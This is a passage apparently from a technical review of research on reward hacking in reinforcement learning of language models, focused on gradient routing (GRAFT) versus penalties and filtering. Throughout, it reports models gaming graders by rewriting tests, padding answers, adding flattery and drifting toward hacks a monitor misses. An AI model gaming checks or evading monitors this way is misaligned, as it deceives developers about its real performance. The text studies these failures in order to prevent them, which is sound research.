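After training, the developer removes the forget adapter and deploys the model with only the retain adapter. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, each batch had 1,024 target rollouts and 64 anchor rollouts, and training lasted 200 steps. A simple implementation needs separate passes through the model for the different kinds of rollout, but Ward and colleagues expect this overhead to nearly disappear at larger scales.

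### How this differs from a penalty

In GRAFT, the monitor determines where the model stores what it learns from a target rollout, but doesn't change that rollout's reward. If a detected hack and an undetected one in the same group earn the same reward, they get the same advantage. The model might still discover the undetected hack, but evading the monitor doesn't increase its reward, whereas it would if detected hacks were penalized.

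The drawback of gradient routing is that the model keeps hacking while it trains. Undetected hacks also update the retain adapter, with their full advantage. Routing therefore protects the deployed model only if the forget adapter keeps undetected hacks rare or limits what the retain adapter learns from them.

The forget adapter serves much the same purpose as the one in *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a method for suppressing unwanted traits. In the version Ward and colleagues used for comparison, the developer first trains one adapter on known bad examples and freezes it, then trains a second adapter on the remaining data while the first stays active. GRAFT trains both adapters at once, so its forget adapter can keep learning from new kinds of hack as they are detected.

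### Training the retain adapter alone

The reward on target rollouts measures only how well the two adapters work together, so it would not reveal whether the retain adapter had come to depend on the forget adapter. The anchor rollouts address this by training the model in the form the developer will deploy.

The anchor environment should resemble the target task but have no loophole. Ward and colleagues used medium and hard LeetCode problems as the anchor for Countdown-Code's arithmetic problems, which also involve Python code. Removing the anchor rollouts made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but in two of six smaller environments it reduced performance on the intended task to almost nothing.

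For those smaller environments, they used a variant in which the monitor does affect some rewards. The model was too weak, and the tasks too artificial, to design separate anchor tasks that differed enough from the target task but still helped with it. So they drew anchor rollouts from the target task itself, with only the retain adapter on, and subtracted 2 points from any that the monitor flagged. Anchors made up 128 of every 640 rollouts, so a fifth of the retain adapter's rollouts were under an ordinary reward penalty. The adapter could in principle learn to evade the monitor from these, but it has much less opportunity than if the penalty applied to every rollout.

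Hacks among the anchor rollouts are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. In a supervised version of GRAFT, Ward and colleagues used a random 1% of the unlabelled data as anchors, even though about 44% of the unlabelled data were hacks. In reinforcement learning, an undetected hack among the anchors would directly train the retain adapter to hack, and the next batch of anchors would probably contain more hacks.

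### The baseline and the doubled gradient

GRAFT's baseline is the mean reward of only the unflagged rollouts. This avoids the skewed advantages that masking produced in the group of eight, but it gives each remaining honest solution less influence as detected hacks become more common. An unflagged rollout's own reward is part of the mean subtracted from it, so with n unflagged rollouts, its advantage is only 1 − 1/n of what it would be against the mean of the others. This fraction is three quarters for four unflagged rollouts, half for two and zero for one. Flagged rollouts aren't part of the mean, so their advantages don't shrink. If the monitor flags the whole group, GRAFT uses the mean of all the rewards.

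The doubled gradient compensates for keeping flagged rollouts out of the retain adapter. Without any routing, a small gradient step of size η on a rollout with advantage A changes its log-probability by about

η · A · (‖∇_R log π‖² + ‖∇_F log π‖²)

The two terms are the contributions of the retain and forget adapters. Ward and colleagues make the adapters the same size, so the contributions should be similar. Masking the retain gradient removes the first term, and doubling the forget gradient doubles the second. Together, these changes roughly restore the original total. Without the doubling, the sampled policy would learn detected hacks about half as fast as undetected ones.

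### Why ordinary Adam would undo the routing

Adam divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size. Doubling every gradient in an adapter also doubles this estimate, so the step size stays the same. Adam would therefore cancel much of the effect of the weights 0 and 2.

Suppose all the target rollouts together would give a parameter in the retain adapter a gradient of 1.0, of which unflagged rollouts contribute 0.1. After routing, the parameter's gradient is 0.1. If this persists, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size, which it divides the update by, also falls to about 0.1, so the parameter moves as far as it would have with all the rollouts. The few unflagged rollouts, including any undetected hacks, would then have ten times the intended effect.

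GRAFT avoids this by keeping two versions of the gradient:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · ḡ²

Here g is the routed gradient, and ḡ is the unrouted gradient, with both weights set to 1. The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly the running averages m and v change. The step is proportional to m / √v, so the routed gradient sets the direction and the unrouted gradient sets the scale. In the example, the parameter now moves a tenth as far. For a parameter in the forget adapter that learns only from flagged rollouts, the step is twice as large, which is the intended effect of the doubling.

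### Why the adapters have their own neurons

Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Ward and colleagues tried LoRA for GRAFT and found it separated the two kinds of behaviour less well.

They think the reason is that two LoRA adapters modify the same matrix. In the extreme case, each adapter is free to make any change to the matrix, so the new weights are

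W′ = W + Δ_R + Δ_F

The model depends only on the sum of the two changes, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to each. Every unflagged rollout therefore changes both adapters identically, and the retain adapter learns as much from an undetected hack as the forget adapter does. The numbers r and f in the toy model behave the same way. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of this problem to build up even when the matrices are thin.

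Each MLP adapter has its own neurons. If neurons in the forget adapter already respond to opportunities to hack, an undetected hack can strengthen them without creating similar neurons in the retain adapter. This effect, called absorption, is possible but not guaranteed.

### Separating hacks without labels

Ward and colleagues also cite a concurrent blog post about an attempt to do without a monitor. The method starts with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, calculated here as the average difference between activations on hacked and clean solutions. The solutions are synthetic pairs, so nobody has to label training rollouts.

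The first plan was to use this vector to decide which rollouts to route. It seemed to work in the LeetCode task, but so did an unrelated vector contrasting vampires with werewolves. The experiment included ready-made hacks from another source to save time, and almost any meaningful vector could separate these from the model's own attempts. When all the rollouts came from the model itself, none of the vectors found without labels was accurate enough for routing.

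The post then used the synthetic pairs to give two LoRA adapters opposite starting points, one oriented towards hacks and the other towards clean solutions. All rollouts updated both adapters. After training, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters on. With the hack-oriented adapter removed, it hacked 19.5% of the time and solved 17.2% of the problems. In a control that swapped the starting points, the final model still hacked 22% of the time and solved 15%. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from dividing what the model learned between two adapters and deleting one, regardless of how they were oriented. The runs lasted only 30 steps.

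## Gradient routing tested against filtering and penalties

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in three experiments, two with reinforcement learning and one with supervised training. Only the experiment on the smallest model compares routing with discarding flagged rollouts during reinforcement learning.

| | Countdown-Code | Six toy environments | Terminal Wrench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen3-32B |
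| Training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Supervised |
| What the monitor misses | Two of three kinds of hack | One form of the hack in each environment | A random 80% of hacks |
| Filtering as a baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training seeds | 8 for GRAFT, 3 for each baseline | 3 | 1 |

### Countdown-Code with a partly blind monitor

In this experiment, the monitor could detect only one kind of hack, rewriting the returned test so that it always passes. It did not flag the other two kinds, which included changing the numbers in the problem, and those hacks kept their full reward.

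A reward penalty stopped the kind of hack that the monitor could detect but not the others. In about 26% of rollouts, the penalised model ended up using a kind that the monitor couldn't detect. Khalifa and colleagues had better results with penalties in this task, but their penalty covered every kind of hack.

Ward and colleagues scored each baseline run by its proxy reward minus twice its rate of detectable hacks, both of which a developer can measure. The run with the best score used a penalty and actually hacked in 28% of rollouts, which a developer looking only at the monitor would not have noticed.

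With both adapters on, GRAFT models hacked in up to 38% of rollouts. With the forget adapter removed, they hacked in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. They also solved more problems than the starting model. The paper's text reports a gain of about 16 percentage points on a version of the task where hacking is impossible, but a table in the appendix shows a gain of 19 points in "task performance", from 60.2% for the starting model to 79.2% for GRAFT, without defining the term.

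The two figures may come from different versions of the task. If the table counts correct solutions on prompts with the loophole, every hack replaces an honest attempt. Among rollouts without a hack, the starting model would have solved 63.2% (60.2 / 95.3) and GRAFT 80.5% (79.2 / 98.4). That would reduce the gain to about 17 points and explain more than half of the discrepancy. The rest could be noise, since Ward and colleagues evaluated the starting model only once.

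The undetected kinds of hack never emerged during GRAFT training. The forget adapter learned to rewrite the test, which already earned full reward, so the model gained little by finding another hack. The result therefore shows that GRAFT can avoid pushing a model towards hacks that the monitor misses, but not that ablation removes undetected hacks the model has already learned.

Ward and colleagues didn't test filtering here. It would probably have some of the same problems as the penalty, because if the visible hacks are discarded, training reinforces only the invisible ones.

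### Discarding, penalising and routing in six toy environments

The direct comparison uses a 135-million-parameter model and tasks simple enough that every hack can be defined exactly. The model receives a primary reward for the intended task and a bonus for the hack.

| Environment | Intended task | Hack | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
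| Addition | Add two three-digit numbers | Pad the answer with "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Padding without "indeed" |
| Sorting | Sort a list of digits | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other tokens in between |
| Objects | Answer questions about household objects | The same padding | Padding with "indeed" alone |
| Cities | Answer questions about cities | The same padding | Padding without "indeed" |
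| Personas | Answer questions in one of two personas | Add flattering words | Flattery without "beautiful" |

Only some prompts are eligible for the bonus. In the cities task, for example, the city must be in the Americas, and in the addition task the sum must exceed 1,000.

The objects task shows why each method behaves as it does. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each different padding word adds 0.1, up to 0.3. The penalty in this task is 10 points. If the rewards simply add up, the options for a question about the colour of a jacket are:

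| Answer | Unchanged reward | With the penalty | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Black indeed" | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| "Black, actually, exactly, quite" | 1.3 | −8.7 | Discarded |

Under both the penalty and the filter, the best remaining answer is "Black indeed". A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the monitor never flags that answer.

The extra 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 20 answers remain after filtering, all correct, and only one contains "indeed", that answer's advantage is √19, or about 4.4. It would be the same if the bonus were 0.01. If one of the other answers is wrong, the advantage falls to about 0.7. The incentive to exploit the blind spot therefore grows as the model gets better at the real task.

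With the reward unchanged, using three padding words scores higher than using one. At least two of the three must be words that the monitor flags, so a model trained with GRAFT has an incentive to hack in ways the monitor detects.

Filtering and penalties nearly eliminated detectable hacks, but the models still hacked in undetectable ways at high rates. Models trained with no intervention, or with two adapters and no routing, learned both detectable and undetectable hacks. GRAFT models also hacked before ablation, but they did not favour the hacks that the monitor missed. After ablation, they hacked less than the models from any other method and, on average, did better at the intended tasks than the starting model.

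Part of this might have come from the 2-point penalty on flagged anchor rollouts. But hacking was also very low on average when Ward and colleagues left out the anchor rollouts, so the penalty can't be the main cause. In three environments, however, these models did worse at the intended task than the starting model, and that loss of ability may also explain why they hacked so little there.

In another version, the anchor rollouts came from prompts that don't give the bonus. GRAFT then eliminated hacking even with 16 target rollouts for every anchor rollout. Penalties left some hacking in five of the six environments even when half of all rollouts were anchors. Ward and colleagues caution that training on the anchor prompts alone often led to better task performance, so the gains may not be due to routing.

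A developer could also stop GRAFT too early. Training would normally end when the total reward levels off, but in some of these runs, hacking in the retain adapter fell only after that point.

### Lowering the monitor's recall

In the runs above, the monitor caught every hack of the kind it could detect. Ward and colleagues then made it flag each of those hacks with a probability of 50%, 25% or 10%. Its blind spots stayed the same, so it now had both random and systematic misses.

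GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every level of recall, and often reduced hacking considerably even at 10% recall, but it often did worse at the intended task. The comparison didn't include filtering.

The small penalty put the penalty method at a disadvantage in the comparison. Ward and colleagues fixed it at 2 points for the sweep, although they had used 5 or 10 in four of the six environments. With a recall of p, a visible hack loses 2p points on average, so it still raises the total reward if its bonus is larger than that. This happens when recall is below 15% for the padding tasks, where the bonus is at most 0.3, and below 45% for the flattering words, which can add 0.9. A penalty of 10 points would lower these thresholds to 3% and 9% but would not remove the blind spots.

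GRAFT's success at 10% recall is harder to explain. If the two adapters simply shared each update, the 90% of visible hacks that were not flagged would train both equally, and the flagged 10% would train only the forget adapter, twice as hard. The forget adapter would receive 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 units and the retain adapter 0.9, so the retain adapter would still learn 45% of the hacking, compared with 50% without routing. The large reductions suggest that the forget adapter does more than take its share of the updates, although the penalised anchor rollouts may also have helped.

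### Labelling a fifth of the hacks in Terminal Wrench

Terminal Wrench is a dataset of command-line programming tasks whose graders have known flaws. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate multi-step solutions written by stronger models. Half of these solutions were hacks. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the hacks and left everything else unlabelled.

This set-up tests whether routing makes better use of a few reliable labels than filtering does. Deleting the labelled hacks lowers the overall share of hacks in the data only from 50% to 44%. In Epifano's experiments, a similar deletion had almost no effect on hacking.

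After training, the researchers ran each model on 99 new tasks, with up to 64 turns per task. They tested the models with and without a prompt that told them to pass the checks without doing the intended work. A language-model judge decided which solutions were hacks.

| Training | Hacking when told to | Hacking without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | Below about 5% |
| All hacks filtered out | About 30% | Below about 5% |
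| Two adapters without routing | About 80% | Below about 5% |
| GRAFT | 0% | Below about 5% |

When both models received the prompt to hack, the GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered model. Ward and colleagues read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly.

The results without the prompt matter more for ordinary use but are less clear. The model trained after deleting only the labelled hacks and the model trained on all the data with no intervention both hacked in more than about 5% of tasks. GRAFT stayed below that level, so it did better than a filter using the same labels. But the model with two adapters and no routing also stayed below that level, and it solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT. In this test, deleting either adapter was apparently enough to keep hacking below that level, and routing made a visible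 difference only when the prompt encouraged hacking.

It isn't clear that a model should ignore such a prompt, because the one in this experiment describes an authorised test of the grader in a sandbox, which is legitimate work. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that refusing may be undesirable and treat the result only as evidence that GRAFT can suppress a tendency.

Each result comes from a single training run. With no hacks in 99 tasks, a true rate above about 3% is unlikely for this model, but another run could produce a model with a different rate. Wong, Engels and Nanda concluded in *Steering RL Training* that running several seeds is critical for judging an intervention. The labels were also unusually easy to use, because every labelled example was a hack and the hacks left unlabelled were random. A real monitor would be more likely to miss particular kinds of hack.

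### Three explanations for the effect on undetected hacks

Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms that could limit what the retain adapter learns from undetected hacks.

| Explanation | Countdown-Code | Toy environments | Terminal Wrench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempted exploration | Fits, since undetected kinds never emerged | Fits only where undetected hacks stayed rare | Cannot apply to a fixed dataset |
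| Inoculation | Possible | Possible | Possible, but a fixed adapter did worse |
| Absorption | Possible | Possible, with weak evidence | Possible |

**Preempted exploration** means the model samples fewer undetected hacks because it already earns the reward with detected ones. In the objects task, suppose a group of 32 correct answers contains 28 with three padding words, three plain ones and one with only "indeed" ("Black indeed"). The group's mean reward is about 1.27, so ordinary GRPO would give "Black indeed" an advantage of −1.8, and the model would learn to use it less.

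GRAFT's baseline changes this for the retain adapter because it includes only the four unflagged answers. Their mean is 1.025, so "Black indeed" gets an advantage of +0.8. In the model that generates the rollouts, the 28 flagged answers have much larger advantages and outweigh it. In the retain adapter, the mask removes those 28, leaving "Black indeed" with the only positive advantage. Preempted exploration can therefore keep undetected hacks rare, but it doesn't stop the retain adapter from learning from those that occur. In some toy environments, the model sampled undetectable hacks throughout training, so another mechanism must have operated there.

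**Inoculation** means that each undetected hack produces a smaller update. If the forget adapter already makes all kinds of hacking likely under the combined model, an undetected hack changes that model less. In a simple policy with adjustable logits, the update from an action of probability p is proportional to 1 − p, so raising p from 10% to 90% cuts each update to a ninth of its size.

In reinforcement learning, the same change also makes the model produce the hack nine times as often, so the total update toward the hack stays the same for a given advantage. This offset doesn't occur with a supervised dataset, because the number of hacks is fixed. Inoculation should therefore work better in Terminal Wrench than in the toy environments.

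Inoculation adapters apply the same principle with a hacking adapter fixed in advance. According to *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, they suit traits that are hard to elicit with a prompt, because the developer only needs to be able to train an adapter with the trait. GRAFT outperformed this method on Terminal Wrench, and Ward and colleagues think this suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's performance.

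Under **absorption**, the forget adapter would receive a larger share of each update because it already contains features related to hacking. Ward and colleagues looked in their toy environments for the update pattern that Shilov and colleagues had measured, but found no strong separation between the adapters.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the forget adapter learns more than the hacks the monitor flags. Ward and colleagues trained models in Countdown-Code, then tested them on LeetCode problems with an editable test file. With both adapters on, the models hacked in 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the test's expected answers into the program, a hack that doesn't exist in Countdown-Code. Removing the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%. Both inoculation and absorption require this kind of generalisation, so the result doesn't distinguish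 between them.

None of the three mechanisms fully explains the hacking rate of zero in Terminal Wrench. If the retain adapter simply learned nothing from the hacks, it should hack about as often as the perfectly filtered model, which hacks in roughly 30% of tasks.

A possible reason is that the retain adapter learned to counteract the forget adapter. Half of the training data are hacks, so the combined model learns to hack about half the time. The retain adapter is trained only on the unlabelled data, of which 44% are hacks. Once the combined model hacks more often than that, the average update to the retain adapter pushes hacking down, while the labelled hacks keep pushing the forget adapter up. Removing the forget adapter would then leave a model that hacks less often than the initial model. This explanation rests only on a simple calculation, and Ward and colleagues don't test it. It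 predicts that the retain adapter's hacking rate first rises and then falls, which could be checked by tracking that rate during training.

### Where GRAFT failed or gained nothing

GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than a reward penalty. One possible cause is that unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so part of the skill ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. Honest solutions flagged by mistake would add to this loss because they train only the forget adapter.

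Another cause is that the sampled model may stop producing honest attempts. In the sorting task, prompts that don't reward copying normally include an instruction to reply with only the sorted list. Ward and colleagues removed that instruction, which left only a subtle difference between these prompts and the ones that reward copying. The model then copied the list on every prompt, so GRAFT had no sorted lists to learn from. Penalties did slightly better because they gave the model an incentive to sort on some of the prompts where copying would otherwise have been rewarded.

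GRAFT's performance also depends on which hacks the monitor can detect. Swapping the detectable and undetectable forms made little difference in the cities and personas tasks, which Ward and colleagues attribute to a substantial share of the hacks still being detectable. In the addition task, however, the model hacked about 60% of the time after the swap.

The starting model's behaviour explains part of this failure. In the addition task, about 81% of its hacks were of the detectable form, so the monitor would detect only 19% after the exchange. But the objects task also starts with only 20% of hacks detectable, and GRAFT worked there. The difference may be that the full bonus in the objects task requires words that the monitor flags. In the addition task, if the exchanged monitor ignores any answer that contains "indeed", the model can earn the full bonus without being flagged. Training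 would then fill the batch with undetected hacks, and the forget adapter would have almost no examples of its own to learn from.

In a variant of Countdown-Code, only half of the prompts had a loophole, and the others included a statement that the model couldn't edit the test. The model could still learn arithmetic from those prompts even if it always hacked the rest. All methods performed about equally well on the version without a loophole, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking. GRAFT's lead in the main experiment therefore seems to depend partly on every prompt being hackable. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor or extra parameters, although some of the prompts Ward and colleagues tried described the exact loophole, which a developer might not know.

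The least favorable result for GRAFT comes from the anchor environment. Ward and colleagues trained some models only on the LeetCode anchor problems, which have no loophole, and compared them with the Countdown-Code models on two other programming tests. The LeetCode columns show the version with an editable test file, where performance is the share of hidden tests passed. For methods other than GRAFT, each hacking rate is the sum of the rates for the paper's categories of hack.

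| Training | HumanEval hacking | HumanEval solved | LeetCode hacking | LeetCode performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| GRAFT after ablation | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Anchor problems only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

Training on the anchor problems alone did better in every column. The comparison favours anchor-only training because both tests consist of programming problems, which are closer to the anchor problems than to arithmetic. Still, a developer with a clean environment close to the skills they want may do better to train on it directly. GRAFT is more useful when the flawed task teaches something that no clean task covers.

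Ablation can also reduce task performance when there is little hacking to remove. Ward and colleagues tried five more versions of the prompts. In four of them, the models with both adapters hacked about as often as the starting model, and removing the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

### How the choice of environments affects the comparison

Ward and colleagues selected environments and monitors in which a reward penalty leads to undetected hacking. For the toy environments, they adjusted the hacks until training without intervention produced mostly detectable hacks and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable ones. The first condition gives GRAFT's forget adapter plenty of examples, and the second ensures that the main alternative fails. They didn't choose which hacks were detectable to suit GRAFT, and they report results with the detectable and undetectable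 hacks swapped. But the experiments can't show how often a developer would meet such conditions.

The gradient routing experiments also used only simple rules as monitors in reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't test routing with language-model judges, which have blind spots of their own, as Wong and colleagues showed. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors.

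Ward and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. For example, a developer could lower the reward when a precise rule detects a known loophole, and use a less reliable judge only to choose which adapter learns from a rollout. The penalised anchor rollouts in the toy environments are a small version of this combination.

Penalties may also work well enough when the environments have few loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a large reinforcement-learning run that combined several safeguards. Over several rounds before training, an agent searched the environments for hacks and the developers repaired what it found. During training, a grader gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero and recomputed the group's advantages. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for both models in the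 report.

That figure counts only the hacks the grader confirmed. The penalised model in Countdown-Code would also have looked safe by that measure, even though it exploited a blind spot in about a quarter of its rollouts. Regular audits of the MiMo rollouts, separate from the grader, gave the developers another chance to find hacks the grader had missed, and they used the findings to repair the environments further.

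## What each method assumes about where hacking comes from

Training on filtered data kept hacking near zero in one experiment and increased it in another. Routing reduced hacking in the toy environments but failed in the addition task when Ward and colleagues swapped which hacks the monitor could detect. These results vary partly because hacking can start in several ways, and each method prevents only some of them.

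### Four possible origins

The most familiar explanation for hacking is that the model learns it from rollouts or demonstrations that are recognisably hacks. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a common belief that if a model hacks in deployment, a faulty reward must have reinforced similar hacks in training.

A model can also have a disposition to hack before reinforcement learning starts, which may come from earlier training or from examples that look clean. Khalifa and colleagues' transfer results suggest that this disposition can extend beyond any one trick. Their models learned to overwrite the test in Countdown-Code, but on HumanEval they hacked by copying the visible tests' expected answers into the program. The disposition can also be hard to detect in advance. After Qwen3-8B imitated the contaminated data, its hacking rate on HumanEval was only 3%, but it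 rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues say that distinguishing hacks seeded by earlier training from entirely new ones is an open problem.

Deng and colleagues offer a third explanation. They argue that an imperfect reward is only part of the cause, and that hacking arises more fundamentally when the direction of the updates drifts from the model's usual learning path. They build on earlier work, which found that one leading direction of change accounts for much of the improvement in reinforcement learning and moves almost in a straight line during training.

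Finally, hacking may arise because the reward makes it easier than succeeding honestly, even when nothing is wrong with the model or its data. Khalifa and colleagues stress that reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda, so an otherwise well-behaved model can learn it.

| Method | Where hacking has to come from | What the developer needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
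| Dataset filtering | Bad examples in the fixed data | One reliable check of every example | Hacking appears after a complete filter |
| Screening | Bad examples among the model's own rollouts | A monitor that runs throughout training | Hacking grows although no labelled hack enters an update |
| Reward penalty | A reward that favours hacks the monitor can detect | A monitor, and a large enough penalty | Flagged hacks disappear while others spread |
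| GRIFT | Bad examples with a distinctive gradient | Per-sample gradients and 32 expert-labelled examples | Hacks and honest responses fall into the same cluster |
| MCVL | Experiences that lead to a worse policy | Clean starting data, a reward model and two trained copies per check | The forecast gives a hacking policy a high score |
| Gradient projection | Drift away from honest learning, or along a known hack direction | Clean examples or an estimate of the hack direction | Hacking develops within the permitted directions |
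| Gradient regularization | Sharp peaks in the reward | A second gradient calculation per update | The reward around the hack is flat |
| Gradient routing | A tendency that detected and undetected hacks share | Some correct flags, two adapters and usually an anchor task | Hacking remains after ablation |
| Easier problems | A reward under which honest success is too rare | Problems that the model can often solve | Hacking is equally common at every difficulty |

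### When the evidence conflicts with the assumption

The trusted-direction experiment is evidence against the idea that drift causes hacking. With 5 or 10 trusted directions, protection lasted only about 200 steps, even though the method confined every gradient to those directions. If a model had to leave the trusted subspace to hack, it should not have hacked in this experiment.

The trusted directions may already have been sufficient for hacking, since the method restricts only a layer's outputs and the model can still change which inputs trigger them. Or the optimiser may have moved the weights outside the subspace. A developer could tell these apart by measuring how much of the total weight change lay outside the subspace when hacking began. If almost none did, hacking would not require leaving the subspace, although leaving it might still make a hack faster to learn.

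A different difficulty with dataset filtering is how complete the filter has to be. Khalifa and colleagues found that the share of hacks in the data mattered, which they contrast with earlier work on poisoning attacks, where a fixed number of bad samples was enough regardless of the dataset's size.

The difference matters for large datasets. Suppose 1.2% of 10 million solutions are hacks and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 1,200 hacks make up 0.012% of the data, far below any share that Khalifa and colleagues tested. But if the number of hacks matters rather than their share, 1,200 is more than six times the roughly 187 that led to widespread hacking in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their smaller models may need a higher concentration of hacks, so their result may not carry over to larger models.

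Gradient routing doesn't require the developer to recognise every hack, but it does require that the model still make some honest attempts when trained on the reward. According to Ward and colleagues, sorting is the toy environment where the hack, copying the list, is easiest relative to the intended task. The model also can't copy a list and sort it in the same answer. In the harder version, the model copied on every prompt, and GRAFT could not help because it leaves the reward unchanged.

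### Making honest success easier

Wong and colleagues tested the influence of the reward by changing how hard the problems were. They built three training sets of 992 LeetCode problems each, with average starting performance of 20%, 38% and 49%. The loophole, the reward and the test problems stayed the same.

Without a monitor, every run on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easy set, a statistically significant delay. Even among runs that hacked, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Wong and colleagues think that having more correct answers counteracts the tendency to hack.

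This could work through GRPO's advantages. Suppose one rollout in a group of sixteen is a hack. If three others solve the problem honestly, roughly the average on the hard set, the hack's advantage is √(12/4), or about 1.7. If eight others do, as on the easy set, its advantage is √(7/9), or about 0.9. The first hacks on the easy set would therefore be reinforced about half as strongly as those on the hard set.

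Reinforcing hacks less strongly might only delay hacking. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which lowered the average advantage of the first 50 hacks. The model found its first hack no later than it did without partial credit, but hacking took longer to spread. The overall delay wasn't statistically significant, and the final hacking rates were almost the same.

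The researchers extended all the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps to find out whether they also just needed more time. Hacking and performance barely changed, which suggests that some runs had settled into honest solving. But the original runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, and the description of the extension doesn't give the rate for the additional steps. If the rate stayed low, the models had little chance to change.

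With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance. Four of the twenty unmonitored runs on the easy and hard sets avoided hacking, and all four were on the easy set. If difficulty had no effect, all four would fall on the easy set about 4% of the time. The delay is stronger evidence, and Wong and colleagues saw the same trends in runs with a probe or a judge.

The result also shows that the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome. A successful hack earns full reward even on easy problems, so a model that always hacked would outscore one that sometimes tried to solve a problem without hacking and failed. Yet hacking didn't take over in four of the ten runs. The outcome evidently also depends on which behaviour training reinforces first, and how often.

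Easier problems also helped in the medical task, where the untrained model's average performance was 25% on the standard set and 56% on the easier one. They didn't help the probe in the biography task. A likely reason is that the model doesn't have to be failing at that task to invent facts. It can pad any biography, even when it has learned a lot about the person.

### The same example can have opposite effects

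The contrast between bad examples and training dynamics is less sharp than it first appears. For a small step of size η on a rollout x with advantage A, the log-probability of some behaviour b changes by approximately

Δ log π(b) ≈ η · A · [∇ log π(x) · ∇ log π(b)]

A rollout has no fixed effect on hacking, because both gradients depend on the model's current parameters and the advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group.

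In the three-outcome policy from the worked example, reinforcing a correctly labeled honest success can make hacking less or more likely, depending on the policy's initial probabilities. With the original probabilities, reinforcing the success lowers the log-probability of hacking by 0.09 per unit of advantage. If the policy instead fails 80% of the time, hacks 15% and succeeds 5%, reinforcing the same success raises that log-probability by 0.47, because most of the probability that the update removes comes from failures and some of it goes to hacking.

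Real models differ in the same way. The honest examples in the perfect-labels experiment increased hacking in some models and reduced it in others. The contaminated solutions from o4-mini led to hacking in nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's final attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same two stages of training.

Hacking can come from both particular examples and the dynamics of training. A label describes what an example contains, while the formula describes how training on it would change a given model at a given moment. The two usually agree when a hack is easy to recognise and the model later repeats it. They can disagree when an honest solution includes habits that also lead to hacking, or when almost every other attempt fails.

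It is more useful to ask how much hacking would disappear if certain examples were absent. With a fixed dataset, a developer can test this by deleting the examples and training again. The result is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, because removing rollouts at step 50 changes the model that generates the rollouts at step 51. Comparing runs with and without the deleted rollouts therefore measures the combined effect of the deletion and all the later changes.

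### How imperfect labels blur the evidence

Suppose a developer screens rollouts with a monitor that catches two thirds of hacks, and hacking still becomes widespread. The missed hacks may have taught the model to cheat. Training on honest rollouts may also have strengthened an existing disposition to hack, or made hacking more likely by making failures rarer. The developer can't tell which of these happened from the hacking rate alone.

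Perfect labels remove the monitor's mistakes, but the answer to where hacking comes from still depends on how a hack is defined. In the LeetCode task, screening with perfect labels failed. That failure is evidence against the idea that hacking comes from bad examples only if a correct solution that overwrites the test counts as a good example.

The boundary is even less clear for written reasoning. If any mention of a test case makes an example bad, half of the 146 honest examples in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* are bad. If the reasoning has to state an intention to pass the tests, about a third are. In a spot check of ten reasoning traces, two looked clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. A developer who defines "bad" broadly enough can redescribe almost any disposition as a collection of bad examples, so developers should settle the definition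 before the experiment.

Training with a monitor can also shift a model towards hacks that the monitor is less likely to catch. In the LeetCode runs without a monitor, 42% of hacks included a comment or note admitting that the code was broken, unfinished or inefficient. In runs with a penalty from the Qwen3-235B judge, only 6% did, while the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. The judge was somewhat better at catching hacks that contained an admission and slightly worse at catching those with an explanation. A benchmark built from hacks in unmonitored runs would therefore overrepresent hacks that the judge is better at catching.

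### Compute, lost samples and false positives

Checking data once usually takes fewer resources than monitoring an entire training run. Khalifa and colleagues compare interventions by the information they require. Dataset filtering requires a single exact check of the data, a penalty requires a detector throughout training, and training directly on the true reward requires an exact check throughout. They recommend filtering where a one-time check is feasible and a penalty otherwise.

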